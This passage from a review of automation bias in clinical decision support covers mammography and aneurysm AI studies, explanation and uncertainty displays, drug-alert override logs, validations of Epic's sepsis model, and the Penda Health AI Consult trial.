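Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a real system makes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham used real errors made by a commercial tool. The tool marks suspicious areas and gives each a score out of 100. Ten readers judged mammograms without the tool, then again with it six weeks later. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 cancer-free images on which it had marked something.

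On the cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations on these images, 0.44 a second with the tool and 0.47 without it. But on the images with false marks, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it.

In Meyer's terms for alarms, these readers had more of a problem with reliance than with compliance. They were reassured when an area had no mark, but they could look at a marked area and dismiss it. Chen and colleagues therefore advise manufacturers to prioritize reducing missed cancers, without adding so many marks that reading slows down. However, the study was a small pilot and everyone read without the tool first, so a change in the readers between the two rounds could explain part of either result.

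### Who is protected

Experience seems to help most when the AI reports something that isn't there. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on 20 brain scans. On scans with a false AI finding, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each of these figures is based on only 30 ratings.

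An expert can examine a spot the AI has marked and recognise a harmless variation. When the AI misses a finding, the expert has no particular spot to check, so experience may protect less well against that error. Experience also did not fully protect the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study, who had to choose a point on a scale and may have treated the suggested rating as a second opinion.

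*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found automation bias in its purest form in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though with so few instances the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change. However, people who were short of time moved closer to the AI's wrong answers, which made their errors worse.

### Explanations

An explanation gives the clinician something to check. If a model predicts pneumonia and highlights what is plainly the edge of a rib, the clinician can discard the prediction. But an explanation that sounds sensible can make a wrong prediction more convincing.

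Studies of overall accuracy have mixed results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested explanations based on the features that dermatologists look for. The explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but dermatologists were no more accurate with them than with the AI's predictions alone. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found a significant gain in accuracy among 76 dermatologists, and the gain did not depend on their experience.

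The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced its prediction. The additional gain from highlighting was not statistically significant.

Overall accuracy can rise because people follow more good advice, even if they follow more bad advice too. Orson Xu and colleagues measured these two effects separately in an experiment on skin diagnosis with nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that explanations written by a language model produced the largest gain among lay people when the AI was right, about 13%, and also the largest loss when it was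 wrong, about 21%. If both figures start from the same baseline and both kinds of error are equally bad, lay people benefit overall only when the AI is right more than 62% of the time (21 ÷ 34).

The primary care physicians in the experiment stayed about as accurate when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. Xu interprets this to mean that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence. A fluent explanation of a false alert may therefore be a hazard for wearers and parents, who usually have no clinical training.

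Explanations also take time to read. In Chen's study, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for images with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. Harder images may account for some of the extra time, but each addition to the screen gives the reader more to look at.

The Emory clinicians wanted transparency, but the experiments give little reason to think that explanations will help them catch a model's mistakes. Jabbour has not given up on explanations, though. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, she says that researchers still have a lot to do before clinicians can understand why a model makes its decisions. Meanwhile, explanations can at least suggest what to look at when reviewing a patient, as they did for most of the Australian intensive-care staff.

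### Showing how certain the advice is

Showing uncertainty could help clinicians focus on the weakest advice. The Radiological Society of North America reports that Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output to reduce automation bias. A low probability should prompt clinicians to check the advice before following it, and a high one should discourage needless rejections, but the display can reduce both errors only if the probabilities are accurate.

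*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw the advice alone. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

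Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The score covers sound and flawed advice together, so they must have lost fewer points by rejecting any good advice than they gained elsewhere, but it does not show the size of the loss or the gain. The same group saw both the traffic light and the reminder about general accuracy, so the score cannot separate their effects. Looking at a number and a colour should take only seconds, but a physician who then investigates a red light will need longer.

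The traffic light may work less well in a hospital than it did in this trial. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so there was no reason to expect the three checking models to make the same ones. When a language model makes its own mistakes, others trained on similar text may share them, and the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis. A trial with naturally occurring errors would be a harder test.

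Chen's readers may also have coped well with false marks because the tool displayed scores, and low scores reassured them. On one normal mammogram, the tool marked two areas with scores of 35% and one with a score of 10%. Six of ten readers wrongly marked something for recall when they read it alone, but only two did so with the tool. However, the tool showed no score below 10%, so when it missed a cancer, readers could not tell whether it had come close to marking it.

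### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see a suggestion first tend to start from it and adjust too little. A device can counter this by prompting clinicians for their own judgement before it shows the advice. In Xu's experiment, people deferred more when the AI's suggestion came first. Even physicians did so, and they deferred particularly strongly when the suggestion came with a written explanation.

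*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found that it made much less difference whether physicians consulted the AI before or after forming their own answers. In the study, 70 American physicians worked through up to six difficult cases with a version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other first wrote down its own answers, using ordinary reference sources, and then asked the AI for a second opinion.

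The second group scored 75% before it saw the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards. The group that used the AI from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly better than 82%, but it did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. It also took less time, at 631 seconds a case compared with 688. That difference was significant only after the researchers left out six people who had not followed the instructions, which increased it to 92 seconds.

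The two studies are compatible if we consider the quality of the advice. The AI in the second study scored about 87% by itself (90% in the article's summary), well above the physicians, and nobody planted errors in it. Deferring to a better diagnostician usually helps. Xu's result concerns advice that may be wrong. Clinicians who decide before seeing the advice should therefore catch more of an AI's errors, but also take longer and reject some good advice because they have already made up their minds. Even with good advice, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's second opinion but fell in 12.

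In the study by Everett, Bunning and their team, physicians who asked the AI for a second opinion pasted in their own answers along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case first, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis was still biased towards the physicians' answers. Such a second opinion may repeat a physician's mistake and make it look confirmed. Software could avoid this by sending the model the case alone and adding the physician's answer only after the model has produced its own.

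A decide-first design suits radiologists, who would read the scan anyway, but not sepsis alerts, which are meant to reach nurses who are not thinking about sepsis. The nearest equivalent would be an alert that asks the nurse to assess the patient and shows the risk score and recommended treatment only after she enters her findings. An urgent low-glucose alarm should not be delayed this way.

### Options, confirmations and reasons

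Offering several options, or only a list of treatments to avoid, should also make clinicians think for themselves. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this with 228 critical-care physicians, who chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for difficult sepsis cases. The advice, including its errors, came from a working model. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand, without seeing the AI's advice.

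| Advice shown | Physicians chose a best-rated treatment | Expected rate if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid. No format differed significantly from no advice, although the single recommendation came close. Physicians who received the single recommendation did far better than the advice itself, which a simple count of accepted and rejected recommendations cannot explain.

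The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid, with amounts of fluid along one side and blood-pressure drugs along the other. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often moved one step away from it, for example by accepting the fluids and changing the drugs. They chose these neighbouring treatments in 38.8% of such cases, compared with 25.5% among physicians without advice, though the difference could be due to chance. Choices one step away were much more often among the best treatments than choices further away. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

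The same physicians also showed signs of overreliance. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. When the list of treatments to avoid included a good one, only 4.1% chose it, compared with 15.5% without advice. Several participants who saw multiple options were frustrated by conflicting suggestions with similar confidence.

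Requiring clinicians to confirm a response or give a reason for it makes that response more trouble than the alternative, so the effect should depend on which response has the requirement. If clinicians must confirm before accepting advice, they have a moment to notice an error, but they will also reject some good advice. If they must give a reason for rejecting advice, they will accept more of it, including some that is wrong, because agreeing is then the quickest way to clear the screen.

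The evidence on confirmation steps is weak. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reports that adding one to a mental health tool raised acceptance of AI advice by 23%, but the clinicians were simulated. The program decided at random, with set probabilities, whether each clinician would accept or change the AI's diagnosis, and it turned a change into an acceptance whenever the probability of a change was below a set level. That rule can only raise acceptance, and the result does not show whether the accepted diagnoses were right. Records of hard and soft stops in live hospital systems are a better guide to what real clinicians do.

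A nurse who takes 15 seconds to type a reason for each alert will spend five minutes typing reasons for 20 alerts, and she will probably start choosing whichever reason is quickest to enter.

### Blame for an override

A clinician who rejects advice must also consider what happens if the advice was right. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes simulated consultations between British hospital clinicians and actors playing patients. The clinicians used six different forms of AI support to decide whether to start a patient on insulin or whether to advise a caesarean. Both the clinicians and the actors believed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. The paper calls such clinicians "liability sinks" because they absorb the blame for decisions that developers and hospitals made earlier.

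People's expectations are not the same as a court's decisions. A mock-jury experiment can measure the effect of the AI more directly by asking people to judge the same missed diagnosis with and without an AI warning in the record. If they blame the clinician more when the record contains a correct warning, the warning has added to the clinician's risk even though the mistake is the same. The Shared CAIRE project, which produced Lawton's report, similarly asked another set of clinicians to judge whether the decisions in the simulated consultations were appropriate. Jurors may be less forgiving than clinicians, who know how uncertain such decisions are at the time.

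The decision rule for alerts, *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*), shows how fear of blame could make an override unusable. With *B* at 9 and *C* at 1, a clinician who considers only the patient should act on any alert that is more than 10% likely to be true. If the clinician also faces a personal penalty, *L*, for rejecting an alert that turns out to be right, the threshold becomes *C* ÷ (*B* + *L* + *C*). It drops to 5% if *L* is 10, and to 1% if *L* is 90. At 1%, a physician who is 97% sure that an alert is false will still act on it, even though the button to dismiss it works.

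Requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding a warning could add to the fear of lawsuits that Sepsis Watch raised among Duke's emergency physicians, since each override would leave a signed statement of the clinician's reasons. That statement could also protect a clinician whose reasons were good. Either way, clinicians would be slower to override warnings.

Dratsch has suggested that clinicians rely less on automation when they feel accountable for their own decisions. Accountability is more likely to have this effect if it covers both dismissing true alerts and acting on false ones. If a hospital investigates every true alert its staff dismissed, but never the antibiotics they gave after a false one, staff learn that agreeing with the tool is safer. Clinicians can also avoid the problem by not using the tool at all, which is the "off switch" in the title of Lawton's report.

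### Written cases, frequent errors and short exposure

Most of these experiments used written cases or stored images. Participants had no patient to examine, no colleague to ask and no other patients waiting. A ward nurse can often check an alert in ways a written case does not allow, which would reduce overreliance, but she also has less time, which could increase it. The experiments are more useful for comparing two designs under the same conditions than for predicting how many errors either would cause on a ward.

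The share of wrong advice was also far higher than a hospital should accept. It was 12 in 40 in Dratsch's main set, 3 in 6 in both ChatGPT trials and 28 in 60 in Chen's study. Suppose wrong advice lowers accuracy by 30 points on the cases it affects. It would then lower overall accuracy by 15 points if half the advice is wrong, but by only 0.6 points if 2% is wrong. The benefit of good advice on the other cases may easily outweigh that smaller loss.

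Each piece of wrong advice could have a larger effect in practice than in the laboratory. Participants who see several errors in an hour have reason to become suspicious, but someone who has just seen a hundred correct recommendations has little reason to check the next one. The lung pathology trial had a realistic error rate, which left only 120 wrong recommendations to study out of more than 5,000.

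Few experiments last long enough to show users forming habits. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance, most of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Users may come to trust the tool too much, tire of it, or learn when it is right, and an average over a short trial can hide all of these changes.

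Earlier exposure can also distort the comparison with unaided work. In many trials, including Sivaraman's, the same person handles some cases with advice and some without. A physician who has just seen three recommendations may approach the fourth case differently, even with the AI switched off. Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping the tool at different times for different clinicians, while some use it throughout and others never do. Comparing new users with established ones would show the effect of habit. Comparing clinicians who have just stopped using the tool with those who never had it would show whether they had become worse at working alone, which matters when the tool is unavailable.

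## What happens to alerts in hospitals and clinics: logs and trials

Hospital computer systems log each alert and the clinician's response, often for years, so researchers can find habits in the logs that a short experiment would miss. Most published logs cover rule-based drug-safety alerts, which appear when someone orders a drug that conflicts with the patient's other drugs, allergies or kidney function.

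### What a high override rate means

*Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* cites a 2006 systematic review of studies in which clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of drug-safety alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found a similar range, 46 to 96% across 23 studies, in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts.

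Dismissing an alert is a mistake only if following it would have been better for the patient. The log does not record that, so these figures do not show that clinicians behave unsafely. A reviewer has to read the patient's record to judge whether the alert should have appeared and whether the clinician was right to dismiss it. For example, an alert may correctly report that two drugs interact, but a doctor who has already arranged blood tests to watch for the effect may be right to prescribe both.

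In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) reviewed alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh. Between June 2015 and December 2017, the hospitals' system generated 4.4 million alerts, and physicians overrode 95.2% of them. Four-fifths of the alerts warned of a duplicate drug. For example, a doctor prescribing 9 mg of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, had to combine tablets of different strengths, and this could set off several duplicate warnings.

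Two pharmacists examined 307 of the overridden alerts. They judged that 246 (80%) followed the system's rules and that physicians were right to override 244 (79%). At least 183 alerts must therefore have followed the rules and still been right to override, so the rules themselves need changing.

The pharmacists sampled similar numbers of most alert types, so the 79% does not represent the hospitals as a whole. Duplicate-drug warnings made up 12% of the sample but 80% of all alerts. Weighting each type by how often physicians overrode it raises the share of appropriate overrides to about 87%. That would still leave more than 500,000 mistaken overrides in two and a half years, although the estimate depends heavily on the 37 duplicate-drug warnings in the sample.

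Physicians made their worst decisions on allergy alerts. They wrongly overrode 14 of 37 ordinary drug-allergy alerts and 21 of 37 alerts in a separate "new drug allergy" category. Only about one alert in 300 concerned a drug allergy, so a physician used to clicking through duplicate warnings could easily click through an allergy alert too.

In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. For drug interaction alerts alone, the range was 0% to 95%. These figures vary partly because hospitals have different alerts and reviewers have different standards. Many reviewers accepted "will monitor" as a good reason for an override, but this protects the patient only if somebody then does the monitoring.

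Removing unimportant alerts may help. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices that had screened their interaction alerts to minimize unimportant ones. Clinicians there accepted 40% of the alerts, compared with about 5% of all alerts in Riyadh. Reviewers assessed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and judged 68% of these overrides appropriate. Of the 158 inappropriate overrides, 45 put patients at risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure and 34 put them at risk of serotonin syndrome, a drug reaction that can be fatal.

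A high acceptance rate can also be misleading. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper by staff of the company Altitude, describes a nurse practitioner who rejects a sound recommendation because he has never started a patient on that drug, and a colleague who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. A log would show one disagreement and one agreement, but neither is good evidence about the quality of the advice.

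### Repeated alerts and faulty ones

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations of alert fatigue. Clinicians may get too many alerts to sort the useful ones from the rest, or they may get so used to an alert that they stop responding to it. The team analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

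A typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a further 10% drop in that likelihood. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference.

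If extra reminders cause the 30% drop in acceptance, adding one can reduce the number a clinician acts on. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% acts on an average of 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, her acceptance rate falls to 14% and she acts on 0.56. But the study compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have had patients with more urgent problems. The team adjusted for how many illnesses patients had, which covers only part of that difference. Yearly totals also cannot show how responses change during a busy afternoon.

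This study used repeated alerts as a proxy for useless ones, because 1.6 million alerts were too many to read. Some repeats are reasonable, for example when the patient still hasn't had the vaccine. But a system could wait before repeating a reminder that the clinician has just declined, unless the patient's condition changes.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians lost interest in six new reminders over time. In another study they cite, responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. A hospital could change the appearance of an alert that clinicians have stopped noticing, but this would not help those who get too many alerts.

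Timing also matters. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart "with a very specific goal" and getting an alert about updating the patient's resuscitation status. The alert was relevant to the patient but not to what the clinician was doing, so it was easy to dismiss.

In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) used logs to find faulty alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Its hospitals recorded 51 million alert events in the first half of 2023. About 93% interrupted nobody, because the system displayed them quietly or not at all. Excluding drug-interaction and allergy alerts, about 1,500 different alerts interrupted people, and 11 of these accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff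 overrode those 11 about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

The team showed the override counts and trends to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, analysts and managers, who could explain most of the problems. The most frequent alert warned physicians that nobody had verified the patient's home medicines. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff took no action 99% of the time. Pharmacists do part of the verification, so physicians who opened the task too early got the alert before a pharmacist had finished. Another alert prompted nurses to act on suicide risk because a diagnosis such as depression was on the patient's long-term problem list, whatever the reason for admission.

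An alert about missing infection precautions, which the panel did not recognise, had surged in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic. The surge came around the time the hospitals ended universal masking, which changed the precautions staff had to take. An alert can start to misfire without a change to the software, so hospitals need to watch trends as well as test new alerts before launch.

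Some alerts are harder to remove because they stem from regulatory requirements. The panel attributed four of the eight alerts with consistently high override rates to such requirements, including a prompt to plan a patient's discharge. Override counts miss alerts that should have appeared but didn't, because those leave no override in the log.

### The Epic sepsis model and its successor

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had published a thorough test. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes the best-known validation, from 2021, which covered nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The model's area under the curve (AUROC) was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. AUROC is the probability that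 a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

With an alert threshold of 6, Epic's sepsis model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Clinicians were already treating many of the sepsis patients the model flagged, and only 7% of all sepsis patients were flagged and had not received timely antibiotics. According to Michigan Medicine, Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis at the time clinicians recognised it. A model trained that way can score well by learning what doctors do once they suspect an infection, but by then a warning is of little use to them.

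Results also varied from hospital to hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROC values from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations of the first model.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The new version did better than the first at all four, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. When the threshold at each site was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's PPV was 13 to 26%, compared with 7 to 14% for the first.

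The score needed to reach 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases or send many more alerts than it expected. At Michigan, the new model would flag about 19% of patients, almost the same share as the old one did in 2021, but would catch 60% of sepsis cases instead of 33%. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so this comparison is approximate.

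The 60% figure also excludes some patients. The model is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count, and the researchers excluded people who met the sepsis criteria before then. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there. Some of the excluded patients would have been visibly ill on arrival and needed no prediction, but a hospital should not rely on the model to detect sepsis in this group.

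Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians its scores. Under the research definition of sepsis used to train the model, the PPV was 11.4% at a threshold of 9. Under a definition based on the American government's measure of hospital quality, it was 6.8% at the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms. Fewer than half as many patients met this definition, so more of the alerts counted as false. A PPV is therefore hard to interpret without the definition of sepsis used to calculate it.

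The table compares these results with those for COMPOSER, the San Diego system. The shares of patients that Epic's second version flagged are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| | Epic version 1, Michigan | Epic version 2, four health systems | Epic version 2, Mass General Brigham | COMPOSER, San Diego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | Score of 6 | Scores of 14 to 37, for 60% sensitivity | Score of 9, for 82% sensitivity | Set for 80% sensitivity |
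| Alert volume | 18% of patients | About 5 to 19% of patients | About 21% of patients | About 235 alerts a month |
| PPV | 12% | 13 to 26% | 11% | 20% in earlier testing |
| Alerts answered | Not measured | Not measured | None shown | 94% |
| Patient outcomes | Not measured | Effect not measured | Effect not measured | 9.5% died, against 11.4% expected |
| Study design | Accuracy in past records | Accuracy in live use | Accuracy in silent use | Comparison with earlier patients |

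These PPVs count each patient once, however many alerts they set off. Epic's model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the threshold repeatedly. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Over the whole hospital stay, the figure is 4 to 8. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours would considerably reduce interruptions but not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

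A nurse can probably check four patients to find one with sepsis, but she is less likely to respond to 35 alerts to find one case, particularly if she saw an alert for the same patient an hour ago.

### Do sepsis alerts help patients?

Neither accuracy study of Epic's second version was designed to show whether its alerts help patients. Running the model without showing clinicians the alerts, as at Mass General Brigham, gives the cleanest measure of accuracy because the alerts cannot change what clinicians do. In live use, an alert may prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the usual research definition of sepsis, so the alert could look correct partly because of the orders it prompted. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that any such effect was small.

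The death rate with COMPOSER was lower than among earlier patients, but better staffing or a change in who came to the hospital could explain part of the difference.

Scientific American reports that about 2,000 clinicians at five sites used TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system, in more than 760,000 patient encounters over two years, including more than 17,000 in which the patient developed sepsis. The results suggest earlier diagnosis and fewer deaths, but nobody randomly assigned patients to have the system on or off. Comparing patients by how quickly doctors answered their alerts can also mislead, because a doctor may respond quickly to obvious, treatable sepsis and slowly when a patient has a confusing mixture of illnesses and was more likely to die anyway.

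Random assignment deals with this problem, and a few alert systems have been tested this way. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* divided 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals into nine groups and switched the alert on in one more group every two months, in random order. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial included about 60,000 adults and used a simple rule that alerted the patient's nurse and physician when at least two of three warning signs were present. Hospital mortality was lower with the alert on.

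This trial is better evidence of benefit than any before-and-after study, but the alert did not use a trained model. The trial also ran from October 2019 to July 2021, while Covid-19 was changing hospitals. More wards had the alert later in the trial, so the result depends on how well the analysis separated the alert's effect from other changes over time. Critical Care Reviews adds that even a small reduction in deaths matters at this scale, but that hospitals must weigh it against the harms of false positives, such as complications from antibiotics.

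Another randomised trial, *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, tested a pager message to clinicians when a patient with suspected sepsis was at risk of missing recommended treatment in the first three hours. Of 670 patients whose clinicians received the message, 22.7% got the full treatment, compared with 17.1% of 707 whose clinicians did not. Mortality was almost the same, at 8.4% and 8.3%.

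The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because the message led to complete treatment for only about 6 more patients in every 100. Even if complete treatment cut those patients' risk of death by a fifth, mortality in the whole group would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points. The share of patients who stopped antibiotics early was similar in both groups, so there was no clear sign that the message caused more needless treatment.

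*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, in which an AI model read heart tracings and warned physicians about patients at high risk of death. The trial met its primary outcome of reducing deaths from any cause. This shows that an alert from a trained model can save lives, but not that sepsis alerts do, because they involve different patients, warnings and possible treatments.

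### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of academic training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool uses a large language model to check the record for mistakes while the patient is still there. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works and reports a randomised comparison.

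In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The later version runs by itself. When a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves on, the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI. The prompt includes a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of problems at each level of severity. The reply comes as one of three colours:

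- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to read the message.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. The clinician must read and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can then leave everything as it is.

Penda changed this design several times. It first considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Penda added the green tick because clinicians kept waiting in case a warning was still coming.

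Early versions also sent too many red alerts. Some were triggered by gaps in the patient's history that were normal for a busy clinic. Penda rewrote the instructions to allow these gaps, but kept missing vital signs as a reason for a red alert. It also stopped the tool from recommending tests that its clinics did not have. Another fault was that acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check of a section the clinician was still writing, which could produce another red alert. The engineers changed the trigger to prevent this.

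For the study, Penda randomly assigned about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to use the tool. The final analysis covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it, and nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. The software also ran silently for the group without the tool, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

At first, 35 to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not the clinician had the tool. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved red warnings compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The share of visits in which the first check of any section was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests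 that clinicians were learning to avoid some problems before the tool flagged them.

The repairs and the coaching came close together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A ranking may also encourage clinicians to satisfy the software instead of correcting the treatment, because they can also lower their rate by adding a sentence to the notes that turns the warning yellow. The least responsive clinicians improved but slipped back towards the end of the study.

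To measure errors, 108 physicians rated 5,666 visits from the written record without knowing which clinicians had the tool. During the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval, 7 to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7 to 18%). The tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits. These figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and still found one in about 49% of visits with it.

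The green tick could give false reassurance. Raters found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the final treatment check was green, and a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where the final diagnosis check was green. Red warnings did identify worse care, with treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment check was red. But if a clinician takes the tick as approval and stops thinking about the plan, the tool creates the same reliance problem that Chen's team found among mammogram readers. A tick that meant only "check complete" might be safer.

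Some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. By the end of the study, typical notes were about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without, and raters could judge only what clinicians had written down. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where fuller notes would make the most difference. The raters also agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. Such disagreement, if random, would usually make a real effect look smaller, but it makes the absolute error rates less certain.

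Patients whose clinicians had the tool did not clearly do better. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Most people in primary care recover anyway, so a benefit might be hard to detect this way even in a much larger study.

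Penda reviewed 12 safety reports and found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Each group had one death that the alerts might have helped to prevent. In the group without the tool, the software was running silently in the background and had raised several red warnings about a young adult with chest pain. In the other group, it recommended oxygen and a breathing assessment for an infant. Red alerts did not always appear on the screen that early in the rollout, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw this advice.

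The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The tool prevented one treatment error per 14 visits, so preventing each error took roughly 48 extra minutes of clinicians' time. This is probably worthwhile if the error is a dangerous prescription, but not if it is a missing line of advice and the waiting room is full.

OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and writing. Several of the other authors work for Penda, which built the tool. Random assignment and blinded rating protect against some of the bias this could introduce, and the comparison supports a causal claim about rated errors. But the study tested the tool together with Penda's coaching, so a clinic that installs the software alone should expect a smaller benefit.

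### When an alert should block the order

AI Consult's red alert is a soft stop, because the clinician can acknowledge it and carry on. All the alerts at the Riyadh hospitals were also soft stops, and physicians overrode 95% of them. A hospital with that many overrides may be tempted to use hard stops instead.

A randomised trial published in 2010 tested something close to a hard stop for an interaction between warfarin and another drug. The alert changed what clinicians prescribed, but the researchers ended the trial early because it had delayed treatment that some patients needed. Two drugs that are generally dangerous together may still be the best choice for some patients, such as someone with a serious infection and no good alternative antibiotic, whose doctor can monitor their blood closely.

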